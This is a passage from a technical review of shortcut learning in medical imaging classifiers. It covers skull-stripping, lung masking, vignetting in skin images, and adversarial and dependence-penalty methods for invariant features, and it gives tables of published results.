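Cleaning raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.77 on chest X-rays from a different institution. This result is more relevant to clinical use than the results on animal photographs, but an external test cannot show that deleting any one cue caused the gain.

SilverLining takes about as long as the slower training-time remedies. On 10,000 X-rays, it took 18.2 minutes: 4.7 to find and clean the cues and 13.5 to train. Ordinary training took 14.0 minutes, and GroupDRO and gradient reversal, two training-time methods that later sections explain, were within 0.2 minutes of that. Just Train Twice took 17.9 minutes, and MaskTune, which retrains a classifier after masking the regions it relied on, took 19.8. SilverLining's peak memory was 16.8 GB, more than twice that of ordinary training but well below MaskTune's 27.6 GB. But developers clean a dataset only once, so if they train ten models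 on it, the cleaning adds less than half a minute to each.

According to the supplement, another advantage is that the finished classifier needs no special processing of new images. For some cues, however, new images will still need such processing, as Nauta and colleagues' test with pasted patches showed.

### Skull-stripping and the outline of the brain

Editing every image does not help if the shape of the mask depends on the patient. In skull-stripping, for example, software erases the skull, eyes and scalp from an MRI scan and leaves the brain on a black background. Researchers who train networks to recognise Alzheimer's disease routinely skull-strip all their scans. But the software draws a new mask for each brain, and the black background makes the mask's outline the sharpest edge in the image.

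In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) tested how much networks use this outline. They took 990 scans of 159 patients with Alzheimer's and 990 scans of 201 healthy people of similar age and sex from ADNI, a large North American research collection. After aligning every scan to a standard brain, they prepared eight versions of the data, four showing the whole head and four showing only the brain. In each group, one version kept the normal shades of grey, and the other three reduced the scan to black and white at a low, middle or high brightness threshold.

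The black-and-white versions have no contrast between grey and white matter. At the low threshold, a stripped scan is little more than a silhouette of the brain. The middle threshold also shows the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces that widen as the brain shrinks. The high threshold shows the hippocampus, which Alzheimer's damages early.

Tinauer and colleagues trained the same small network on each version, using ten divisions of the data and three random starting points for each. They tested the networks on 759 scans from two Austrian studies. The table gives mean accuracy.

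| Version | ADNI | Austrian scans |
|---|---|---|
| Whole head, greyscale | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Whole head, low threshold | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Whole head, middle threshold | 72.7% | 51.9% |
| Whole head, high threshold | 78.0% | 69.5% |
| Brain only, greyscale | 81.6% | 72.9% |
| Brain only, low threshold | 78.1% | 58.5% |
| Brain only, middle threshold | 79.6% | 52.2% |
| Brain only, high threshold | 81.6% | about 69% |

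On ADNI, stripping the greyscale scans raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points. But the near-silhouettes alone gave 78.1% accuracy, so most of the performance on stripped scans did not require detail inside the brain. The heat maps support this explanation, since those for stripped greyscale scans mainly highlighted the boundary of the brain and resembled the heat maps for silhouettes (correlation 0.58) far more than those for whole heads (0.13).

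*A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer’s disease detection* reports a similar gain from skull-stripping, which raised an MRI classifier's accuracy from 78.2% to 82.0%, but attributes it to the removal of noise and irrelevant features. A gain on one dataset fits either explanation. The Austrian scans are more informative because removing noise should help there too, yet the advantage of stripping shrank from ten points to less than one.

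The stripping software may be part of the reason. Tinauer and colleagues counted the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that remained in each scan. The counts differed systematically between the ADNI and Austrian groups for stripped brains, but were similar for whole-head scans. This difference would bias the diagnoses of a network that relies on brain size. But stripping can't be the only cause of the failures, because the whole-head network at the middle threshold also fell from 72.7% to 51.9% without any stripping.

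It is debatable whether the outline is a spurious cue. Alzheimer's shrinks the brain, and doctors use loss of volume as a sign of it. In an earlier study of 418 people, *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022) fitted a simple statistical model to the volumes of the whole brain, the grey matter and the ventricles. The model's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 82.0%. Their networks scored between 77.7% and 82.1% on stripped scans, so the networks may have learned little more than how to measure shrinkage.

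The 2025 paper calls this shortcut learning because the networks relied on volume rather than on finer changes in the tissue. That use of the term seems too broad, since real shrinkage is evidence of the disease. The spurious part is whatever the software adds to or cuts from the outline, which can vary with the scanner and the hospital. The classifier sees both effects combined in the same outline, and accuracy on ADNI alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

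The 2022 study also tried using the brain mask without erasing anything. At each training step it computed a heat map R, which divides a fixed total of relevance among the voxels, and added a term to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} - \sum_{v} M_v R_v$$

The mask M is 1 inside the brain and 0 outside. Because the total relevance is fixed, raising it inside the brain lowers it outside. The network still receives the whole head, so the mask creates no artificial edge. With scans aligned to a template by a linear transformation, balanced accuracy was 74.3% for whole heads, 79.5% for stripped brains and 86.2% for whole heads with the extra loss term. The heat maps also shifted from the brain's outline to deep tissue beside the ventricles, although the loss rewarded relevance anywhere inside the mask. These figures are probably optimistic, because the networks were tested on the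 same scans used to select them and not on scans from a second hospital.

### Lung masks and lung crops

The outline of a lung mask on a chest X-ray causes the same problem, and the mask also removes tissue. If the mask leaves out a diseased part of the lung, the dent in its outline may reveal the disease even though the diseased tissue is no longer visible. A rectangular crop around both lungs keeps the heart and the tissue between and around the lungs. It also reveals much less about the mask, because after resizing the only remaining clues are the rectangle's proportions and magnification.

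Sutariya and Petersen (2026) compared the two methods in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*. They trained a network to recognise 11 conditions in 34,400 frontal X-rays, one per patient, from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. They tested it on 1,430 other MIMIC-CXR images and 51,627 images from CheXpert. To avoid cutting too close to the lungs, they extended each lung mask by 60 pixels on an image 1,024 pixels wide. They also tried CLAHE, a filter that evens out local contrast.

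They were mainly interested in race as a possible cue. To measure how much information about race each diagnostic network had retained, they froze the network and trained a new output layer to predict race from its features. The table gives mean AUROC over five runs.

| Preprocessing | Diagnosis, internal | Diagnosis, external | Race, internal | Race, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 0.742 | 0.639 | 0.623 |
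| Lung masking | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.630 | 0.566 |
| Lung cropping | 0.763 | 0.738 | 0.641 | 0.593 |
| CLAHE | 0.765 | 0.738 | 0.642 | 0.624 |

Masking lowered diagnostic AUROC by only 0.005 on the internal test but by 0.046 on the external one. A developer with data from a single hospital would have seen almost no harm. Lost tissue alone does not easily explain this pattern, because the classifier lacked the same tissue in both tests. Sutariya and Petersen suspect that networks learn to use the abrupt edges of the mask, which may look different in another hospital's images. The network may also have compensated for the missing tissue with features peculiar to the Boston hospital. Their experiment does not separate these explanations. Poor segmentation is a less likely explanation, since they had excluded X-rays with unreliable masks. Masking might do more harm in routine use, where nobody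 can exclude such patients.

Cropping, by contrast, barely changed diagnostic performance on the external test. Sutariya and Petersen conclude that cropping can reduce the encoding of race while preserving accuracy, but only the external results support the claim about race. On the internal test, race prediction hardly changed with any method, and it was slightly better with cropping than with no preprocessing. The features therefore still contained about as much information about race as before, at least for patients from the hospital that supplied the training data. The external decline in race prediction under masking is also hard to interpret, because diagnosis worsened too and the features may have become less useful for any task at the second hospital.

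A classifier's features can contain information about race without the classifier using it for diagnosis. The average difference in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups is a more direct measure. Cropping reduced this difference from 0.078 to 0.068 on the external test and raised it from 0.033 to 0.035 on the internal test. Large effects were perhaps unlikely because Sutariya and Petersen's baseline already included several methods known to reduce bias, and because other researchers have predicted race from only the distribution of grey levels in an X-ray, which cropping does not erase. Cropping is a safer choice than masking for removing objects outside the lungs, but these results give little reason to expect it to remove a diffuse cue.

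Swaraj, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) still recommend lung masking in *Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary?*. They trained networks to detect COVID-19 in about 4,300 X-rays. The best network reached an accuracy of 97.3% on whole images, and their final system reached 94.9% on segmented lungs. They prefer segmentation despite the lower score because heat maps for whole images often highlighted areas outside the lungs, while those for segmented images did not. Their concern is reasonable, since classifiers can do well even with the lungs hidden, and the lower score may only reflect the loss of a spurious cue. But once everything outside the lungs is black, a heat map has little else to highlight, so it is weak evidence that the network has learned signs of disease. If the network relied on the edge of the mask, the heat map would also appear to highlight the lungs. Without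 a test at another hospital, we cannot tell whether the segmented system is more reliable.

### Dark corners in skin images

The dark ring of vignetting contains no tissue, so covering it loses none. Cropping it out is riskier. The largest square that fits inside a circle covers 64% of the circle's area, so a square crop discards more than a third of the visible skin. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) point out that such a crop can cut off part of a large or off-centre lesion.

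Pewton and colleagues tested inpainting. Their training images had no dark corners, so the classifier could not have learned them as a spurious cue. All 4,124 test images, half of them melanomas, did have dark corners, and these still misled the classifier. When the corners were large, it labelled almost every lesion a melanoma, with a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.01. They link this to the dark brown or black colour of many melanomas.

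Filling large corners inward from their edges raised specificity to 0.50 and lowered sensitivity to 0.72. Among the 423 melanomas and 423 other lesions in this group, that means roughly 207 fewer false alarms and 114 more missed melanomas. AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold for classifying a lesion as melanoma, rose from 0.58 to 0.68, so the classifier had become better at ranking the lesions. Part of the sensitivity was lost because the classifier no longer labeled nearly every lesion a melanoma. A clinic could recover some of it by lowering the threshold, but this would also produce more false alarms.

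Pewton and colleagues also added artificial dark corners to the training images of both classes, leaving the test images unchanged. They tested a hard-edged version and a more realistic soft-edged one. The table gives AUROC by the size of the real corners.

| Method | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Inpainting of test images | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
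| Training with soft-edged corners | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Training with hard-edged corners | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Hard-edged training and inpainting | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Inpainting did not help with small corners, where there was little to correct. Training with artificial corners worked better than inpainting for small and medium corners, but not for large ones. With large corners, soft-edged training overcorrected, and the classifier found only 39% of melanomas at its usual threshold. Combining hard-edged training with inpainting gave the highest AUROC for medium and large corners, perhaps because the training made the network less sensitive to imperfect fills. Even so, an AUROC of 0.71 is far below the 0.88 that the untreated classifier achieved on validation images without dark corners. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the two sets of images, which inpainting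 cannot correct.

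## Training the classifier's features to carry no information about the cue

Adaptive invariance training can leave the images unchanged and act on the features, which are the numbers a network computes from an image before its last layer turns them into a diagnosis. If the features contain no trace of a chest drain, the diagnosis cannot depend on the drain, even though the pixels still show it. Training needs no masks, which helps with diffuse cues such as scanner noise. But it is difficult to remove the cue from the features without also removing the signs of disease when the two nearly always occur together.

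### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses three connected networks. An encoder turns the image into features, a disease head predicts the disease from them, and a cue head predicts the cue from the same features. With θ for the encoder's weights and ψ for those of the heads, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{disease}}(\theta, \psi_D) - \lambda\, L_{\text{cue}}(\theta, \psi_C)$$

Both terms are cross-entropies. On each batch of images, the disease head's weights change to lower the disease loss, and the cue head's weights change to lower the cue loss, so the cue head gets better at detecting the drain from the features. The encoder's weights change to lower L, which means lowering the disease loss and raising the cue loss. This removes whatever trace of the drain the cue head was using. If another trace remains, the cue head learns to use that one, and later updates to the encoder remove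 it. Developers discard the cue head once training ends.

In 2015, Ganin and Lempitsky found a way to do all this in a single pass, which *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) also describes. A gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the cue head and passes the features forward unchanged. When training works backwards to compute how each weight should change, the layer flips the sign of everything that comes from the cue head. The cue head still learns to predict the cue, but the encoder's weights change in the direction that makes that prediction worse.

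A larger cue loss is not always better. If half the images contain the cue, a head with no information about the cue can predict 50% for every image, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.69. A loss above 0.69 means that the head is making confident but wrong predictions, and if it is wrong every time, reversing its predictions recovers the cue. The confusion loss instead trains the encoder to bring the head's output as close as possible to 50%.

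*Skin Deep Unlearning* (Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2022) tested both versions on skin images. From 35,574 photographs in the ISIC collection, the researchers built a training set in which surgical ink was a strong cue for melanoma, by removing the inked benign lesions and duplicating the inked melanomas. They built a second training set the same way for rulers. The test set was 130 lesions, 23 of them malignant, photographed both with and without ink. To test the ruler cue, they pasted rulers onto the ink-free photographs. The table gives mean AUROC over six runs.

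| Training | Plain | Ink | Plain | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| Confusion loss | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Both | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

The first two columns are for networks trained with the ink cue, and the last two are for networks trained with the ruler cue. Every version recovered some, but not all, of the lost performance. Gradient reversal was best for ink and worst for rulers, so the choice of version matters, and the best one is hard to predict. There were few lesions, they were easy to classify, and the cues were artificially strong. Still, oversampling could not have balanced these training sets, because they had no inked benign lesions to copy.

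Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also tried to make the features independent of the camera, using image size as a stand-in for the camera model. They tested five network designs on five sets of images, most from outside the training collection. Compared with ordinary training, the confusion loss raised AUROC in 18 of the 25 combinations, gradient reversal in 10, and the two methods together in 16. With ResNet-101, the confusion loss lowered AUROC on all five sets.

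### Penalties on dependence between two sets of features

A second family of methods gives the cue its own place in the features. The encoder's output has two parts, z₁ and z₂. The disease head uses only z₁ and the cue head only z₂, and a penalty D discourages the two parts from sharing information:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L_{\text{disease}}(z_1) + L_{\text{cue}}(z_2)\big) + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2)$$

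Both heads are now trained cooperatively with the encoder instead of adversarially. Since z₂ contains the cue, keeping z₁ independent of z₂ should keep the cue out of z₁. Müller and Berens compare three choices of D.

Distance correlation starts from the distances between images. For every pair i and j in a batch, the method computes how far apart their z₁ features are and how far apart their z₂ features are. It centres each table of distances by subtracting row and column averages, which gives the values a and b in

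$$\text{dCov}(z_1,z_2)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\,b_{ij}}, \qquad D=\frac{\text{dCov}(z_1,z_2)}{\sqrt{\text{dCov}(z_1,z_1)\,\text{dCov}(z_2,z_2)}}$$

D is high when images that are close together in z₁ also tend to be close together in z₂. In the full population, D is zero only when z₁ and z₂ are independent.

Mutual information is the amount that one part of the features reveals about the other. No simple formula gives it for the output of a neural network, so the method trains yet another network, T, to tell true pairs (z₁ and z₂ from the same image) from shuffled pairs taken from different images. The better T can do this, the more the two parts have in common:

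$$I(z_1;z_2) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T}\big]$$

The estimate is slow to compute, because T needs many updates for each update of the encoder. It is also only a lower bound on the mutual information, and Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) warn in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* that reducing a lower bound does not necessarily reduce the mutual information itself.

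The third choice, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures how much two distributions differ. Müller and Berens use it to make the distribution of z₁ match that of z₂. This seems to be the wrong target, because two variables can have the same distribution and still depend on each other. If z₂ were an exact copy of z₁, for example, the discrepancy would be zero even though z₂ depended completely on z₁. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) instead uses MMD to compare the features of images that have the cue with those of images that lack it. That discrepancy is zero exactly when the features are independent of the cue.

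### The cost of marginal invariance

In their basic form, all of these methods aim at marginal invariance, meaning that the features, and therefore the predictions, should be independent of the cue over the whole training set. When the disease is more common among images with the cue, this goal conflicts with accuracy. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove how large the conflict is in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. They were studying fairness between groups of people, but their proof holds for any binary cue.

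Let p₁ be the prevalence of disease among images with the cue and p₀ the prevalence among the rest. Under marginal invariance, the classifier flags the same share q of images in both groups. In the group with the cue, a share p₁ has the disease while the classifier flags a share q, so at least |p₁ − q| of its answers there must be wrong. The same holds for the other group with p₀. Adding the two error rates e₁ and e₀ gives

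$$e_0 + e_1 \;\ge\; |p_0 - q| + |p_1 - q| \;\ge\; |p_1 - p_0|$$

If disease prevalence is 95% among images with the cue and 5% among those without it, the error rates in the two groups sum to at least 0.90. For example, a classifier that flags 50 of 100 images in each group must miss at least 45 of the 95 diseased images with the cue and raise false alarms on at least 45 of the 95 healthy images without it. Its average error is therefore at least 45%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

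The constraint also makes the classifier rank images less accurately. Suppose a classifier can identify both the disease and the cue perfectly but must give images with and without the cue the same distribution of scores. Its best ranking puts the few healthy images with the cue at the bottom of their group and the few diseased images without the cue at the top of theirs. If the cue and the disease agree in 95% of images, and half the images have the cue, its AUROC is only 0.60.

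The adversarial loss contains the same conflict. A perfect diagnosis predicts the cue with 95% accuracy, even if the classifier has never used the cue, so a well-trained cue head would lower its cross-entropy from 0.69 to 0.20. The total loss is then −0.20λ for features that give a perfect diagnosis and 0.69 − 0.69λ for features that carry no information about the diagnosis or the cue. Above a λ of about 1.4, the uninformative features have the lower loss.

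Real correlations are usually weaker. In the Munich table, 66% of drained patients and 8% of undrained ones had a pneumothorax, so the two error rates must sum to at least 0.58. Zhao and Gordon point out that the bound treats the groups equally whatever their size, and that overall error can stay small if the minority bears most of it. A classifier that flagged 8% of patients in each Munich group could have an overall error as low as 17%, but it would be wrong about at least 58% of the drained patients. (Always answering "no pneumothorax" gives an overall error of 25%.)

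Partial invariance lowers the bound on the two groups' summed error by the difference between the rates at which the classifier flags them. Zhao and Gordon tested this by predicting income from US census data while training the features to hide gender. As they raised the weight of the adversarial term from 0.1 to 50, the gap in flagging rates fell from 0.190 to 0.028 and the summed error rose from 0.278 to 0.360. The theorem gives only a minimum error, which is 0.17 at the highest weight, so most of the observed error had other causes.

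### Conditional invariance

A perfect classifier breaks marginal invariance. It flags 95% of the images with the cue and 5% of those without, because that is where the disease is. Conditional invariance asks only that predictions be independent of the cue among images with the same true label:

$$\text{marginal: } f(X) \perp A \qquad\qquad \text{conditional: } f(X) \perp A \mid Y$$

A perfect classifier satisfies the conditional version because it flags every diseased image and no healthy one, with or without the cue. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) makes a similar point about equal error rates across groups, a criterion that a perfect classifier also meets.

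Conditional invariance also gives the stability that developers want. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, prove this for chest X-rays with the patient's sex as the cue. Write R with subscripts a and y for the average loss on images with cue value a and label y. The overall loss is

$$R = \sum_{y} P(Y{=}y)\,\big[P(A{=}0\mid y)\,R_{0y} + P(A{=}1\mid y)\,R_{1y}\big]$$

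Under conditional invariance, the two losses inside the brackets are equal, so the average loss does not depend on what fraction of the images with a given label contain the cue. The classifier therefore has the same average loss on the ordinary, balanced and inverted test sets, but only if the disease is equally common in all three and the images in each of the four combinations of label and cue have the same appearance in each set. Conditional invariance does not guarantee a small loss, because a classifier that gives every image the same score also satisfies it.

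Funke and colleagues show how requiring marginal independence affects a model when the underlying quantities are correlated. In their simplest example, a linear model must recover two quantities from noisy measurements of them. The quantities have a correlation of 0.8 in the training data and zero in the test data.

| Constraint | Variance explained, training | Variance explained, test |
|---|---|---|
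| None | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Marginal independence | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Conditional independence | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Without a constraint, the model predicts the first quantity as 0.81 times the measurement of that quantity plus 0.14 times the measurement of the second. It uses the correlated measurement to reduce noise, much as a classifier uses the drain when the lung is hard to read. Under marginal independence, the weights become 1.07 and −0.46, because the model can cancel the real correlation only by counting the second measurement as evidence against the first. A classifier under the same constraint would treat a drain as a sign of health. Funke and colleagues saw the same overcorrection in photographs of faces, where the marginal penalty gave good accuracy when the correlation was reversed but poor accuracy on data like the training set.

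Whether to use the conditional or the marginal penalty depends on how the data were produced. According to *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), the conditional penalty is correct when the label causes the image, as a disease causes its signs on an X-ray. The marginal penalty suits some problems in which the input causes the label. The conditions that the two penalties enforce are generally incompatible, and enforcing the wrong one may discard more information than necessary.

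Even the conditional version suits chest drains poorly. Makar and D'Amour assume that the disease looks much the same whatever the value of the cue, and they give heart traces from children and adults as an example where this assumption fails. A drain removes air, so a drained pneumothorax is probably smaller and harder to see than an untreated one. An imperfect classifier that ignored the drain would still give the drained pneumothorax a lower score, and the penalty would treat that difference as dependence on the drain.

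Conditional independence also applies to groups of patients rather than to individuals. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows that it puts no limit on how much a prediction may change when only the cue changes. For example, if adding a ruler raised the scores of half the benign lesions and lowered those of the other half by the same amount, the distribution of scores could stay the same even though every score depended on the ruler. Tests that paste the cue into an image, such as the one with coloured patches, can detect this dependence.

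### Conditioning in brain scans and hand X-rays

*Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications* (Zhao, Adeli and Pohl, 2020) builds conditional invariance into an adversarial network called CF-Net. The encoder and disease head train on all the images, but the cue head trains only on a subset in which the label is constant or unrelated to the cue. The cue head's loss uses the squared correlation between its predictions and the true cue instead of cross-entropy, so the cue can be continuous, such as age.

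The first test was recognising HIV infection in brain MRI scans from 122 patients and 223 healthy people. The patients were older on average, so signs of ageing predicted infection. Because HIV also accelerates brain ageing, Zhao and colleagues trained the cue head only on healthy people, to remove the effect of normal ageing and keep that of the disease. Balanced accuracy rose from 71.6% with ordinary training to 74.1% with CF-Net, a difference that could be due to chance. On a subset with matched ages, the rise from 68.4% to 74.2% was statistically significant. Detection improved most among younger patients, from 36% to 63% in the matched subset.

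A second experiment directly compared marginal and conditional training. The network had to tell boys from girls in 674 brain scans of adolescents. Pubertal development was the cue, because the girls were further along than boys of the same age. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Cue head trained on | All | Matched for puberty | Early puberty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue head | 90.3% | 87.3% | 79.5% |
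| Everyone | 83.0% | 83.3% | 74.1% |
| Girls only | 85.2% | 84.3% | 78.2% |
| Boys only | 88.8% | 88.5% | 87.8% |

Training the cue head on everyone, which aims at marginal invariance, lowered accuracy even on the matched subset. Training it only on boys raised accuracy slightly on the matched subset and by eight points among those in early puberty. Training it only on girls did not help, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the small number of girls with low development scores. Conditioning on one class therefore requires the cue to vary enough within that class for the cue head to learn from it.

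For a continuous label, they built the subset by resampling. The task was to estimate bone age from 12,611 hand X-rays, in which the boys were older than the girls. They trained the cue head on 10,000 boys and 10,000 girls, sampled with repetition so that the ages of the two groups matched. The average error fell from 13.8 months to 11.2. Without the matching, the error stayed close to that of ordinary training.

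Makar, Packer and colleagues apply the same remedy to the whole training set. They give each image the weight

$$u(y,a) = \frac{P(Y{=}y)\,P(A{=}a)}{P(Y{=}y,\,A{=}a)}$$

and then penalise the difference between the features of images with and without the cue. For the Munich data, an undrained pneumothorax gets a weight of 3.0 and a drained one 0.37. After weighting, 25% of patients in both groups have a pneumothorax, the lower bound on error drops to zero, and marginal invariance no longer excludes the perfect classifier. Makar and colleagues show that the penalty without the weights leads to a biased classifier. The weights alone would be enough with unlimited data, but in a real dataset they make training noisy, because a few images count for so much, and the penalty reduces this noise. Zhao and Gordon had ended their paper by suggesting that someone try such weights.

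### Ten methods on three datasets

Müller and Berens tested these ideas side by side. They trained networks on three tasks, each with a known cue:

| Images | Task | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0–4 or 5–9 | Thin or thick strokes |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Fluid around the lung | Patient's sex |
| Retinal scans | Drusen (deposits under the retina) | Artificial filter that removes a narrow band of frequencies |

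None of these cues is a localised object that a detector could mark and delete. Müller and Berens selected the training images so that cue and label agreed in 95% of them, with both labels about equally common. They also rebalanced the data by repeating the rare combinations of cue and label until all four combinations were equally frequent. They used rebalancing alone and together with each of the other methods. The encoder produced only two numbers for z₁ and two for z₂.

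In the inverted test sets, 95% of images had the combinations that were rare in training. The table gives mean AUROC over five training runs.

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
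| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Mutual information + rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| MMD | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Ordinary training on chest X-rays did slightly worse than chance. Distance correlation alone barely improved on it, and adversarial training improved on it by less than half as much as rebalancing did. The four best methods scored 0.84 to 0.85, too close to rank because their results varied by three to five points between runs. The differences were smaller on the balanced chest X-rays, where ordinary training and distance correlation scored 0.79, adversarial training 0.83, and rebalancing, mutual information, and distance correlation with rebalancing all 0.88. These methods did not lose accuracy by gaining independence from the cue.

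Agreement of 95% is extreme, though Müller and Berens cite a widely used COVID-19 dataset in which nearly all the positive images came from one source. They also tested weaker and stronger correlations. For digits, no method helped much until agreement exceeded 85%, and for retinal scans the gains began at about 90%. At 98%, the best methods gained 25 to 30 points on digits and up to 50 on retinal scans. On chest X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%, while adversarial training without rebalancing got worse above 90%.

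Some methods with similar AUROC differ in training time. On chest X-rays, ordinary training took 6 minutes, rebalancing took 2 minutes, distance correlation with rebalancing took 3 minutes, and mutual information took 52 minutes. On the digits, mutual information took more than eight hours, compared with one minute for ordinary training.

### Does the error bound explain the results?

According to the derivation, a penalty on marginal dependence will conflict with learning the diagnosis when the cue and the diagnosis agree in 95% of cases, and rebalancing will remove the conflict. The results for distance correlation on inverted chest X-rays fit this prediction, since adding rebalancing raised its AUROC from 0.49 to 0.85. But rebalancing alone gave 0.84, so the penalty may have added nothing on these images. The retinal scans are better evidence that the two methods complement each other,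 because the combination reached 0.98, compared with 0.90 for rebalancing alone and 0.88 for distance correlation alone.

Mutual information is an exception, because it penalises the same marginal dependence but did as well without rebalancing as with it. An earlier version of the benchmark, *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024), helps to explain why, because it also reported AUROC on held-out chest X-rays with the same 95% agreement as the training images. Each common combination had 10,400 training images and each rare one had 546.

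| Method | Training correlation | Balanced | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0.458 |
| Distance correlation | 0.983 | 0.830 | 0.534 |
| Adversarial | 0.955 | 0.849 | 0.674 |
| Mutual information | 0.938 | 0.924 | 0.877 |

Full marginal invariance would have capped the first column at about 0.60. Every method scored well above that, so none achieved the independence that its penalty describes. With mutual information, z₂ still predicted the patient's sex almost perfectly (AUROC 0.985), and z₁ still predicted the disease well. Since sex and disease nearly always agreed in these images, the two parts must have remained strongly dependent. Training removed the reliance on sex but not the dependence that comes from the labels. The estimator may have missed that dependence, which would be consistent with the warning from Funke and colleagues. If so, the method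 worked because it did not make the two parts independent.

Distance correlation failed in a different way. Its performance on images like the training set fell by only 0.002, without the larger drop expected from invariance, so the penalty hardly changed the classifier. The conflict described by the bound could explain this if the disease loss outweighed the penalty during training, but so could a penalty weight that was too small. Model selection may also have contributed. Müller, Fay and colleagues chose the final model in each run by its loss on validation images with the training correlation, which favours models that keep using the cue. In the rebalanced runs, the validation images were balanced too. The bound therefore gives a good reason to rebalance before adding a marginal penalty, but it does not explain which penalties succeed without rebalancing.

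### Cue information behind a good AUROC

Müller and Berens measured how much information about the cue remained in the features z₁. For each image in the balanced test set, they found the 30 images with the most similar z₁ and predicted the cue by majority vote among them. An accuracy of 50% means that the prediction was no better than chance.

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
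| Ordinary training | 80% | 85% | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 84% | 67% | 80% |
| Adversarial | 59% | 69% | 76% |
| Distance correlation | 64% | 76% | 77% |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| Mutual information | 48% | 52% | 53% |
| MMD + rebalancing | 98% | 60% | 96% |

Rebalancing had an AUROC of 0.97 on inverted digits, yet stroke thickness could be predicted from its features slightly more often than from those of ordinary training. Rebalancing makes the cue useless for predicting the label, so the disease head learns to ignore it, but nothing in the loss removes it from the features. This does no harm as long as the head is unchanged. If a hospital later retrains the head on its own correlated data, the head can learn to use the cue again, as Kina and Petersen argued for frozen encoders.

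The results for MMD with rebalancing support the objection to its target. On retinal scans, z₁ predicted the cue with 96% accuracy and z₂ predicted the disease with 80%, so each part contained much of the information meant for the other. Müller and Berens suspect that this happened because kernel measures are sensitive to the distribution of the features. A simpler explanation is that matching the two distributions does not require the parts to be independent.

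Adversarial training left 69% of the cue on chest X-rays and 76% on retinal scans, more than its loss would suggest. The encoder is trained only to make one cue head fail, so another method may still recover the cue. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a new cue head from scratch on CF-Net's finished features. Its age predictions for healthy people correlated with their true ages at 0.12, compared with 0.95 for the features of an ordinary network. This is a stronger test than checking that the original cue head fails during training, but no such test can prove that the cue is gone, because a larger predictor might detect what a small one misses.

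### Several cues at once

Clinical images rarely have only one cue. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) extends the mutual information penalty to several. Its encoder produces one set of features for the diagnosis and one for each cue, and a single estimate measures the mutual information between the diagnostic features and all the cue features together. The method also gives each cue an adjustable weight, and it rescales the separate losses so that the cues, which are easier to learn, do not dominate training.

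In the first experiment, the network classified brain scans as coming from younger or older people. Sex and the source study (German or British) each predicted the age group correctly in 90% of the 2,896 training images. The table gives accuracy.

| Method | Training correlation | Balanced | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.3% | 70.2% | 27.2% |
| Rebalancing | 91.8% | 87.3% | 81.9% |
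| Distance correlation | 96.2% | 73.4% | 41.7% |
| Mutual information, one cue at a time | 74.4% | 58.9% | 45.7% |
| MIMM-X without the additions | 46.3% | 53.5% | 54.0% |
| MIMM-X | 84.2% | 82.6% | 82.8% |

Removing either cue alone left the network able to use the other. Without its two additions, MIMM-X did no better than guessing. Training may simply have failed, but strict marginal invariance would produce roughly the same result, because with 90% agreement and equal groups it caps accuracy at 60% on data like the training set. The full version far exceeds that cap, so it must also have left some of the dependence in place.

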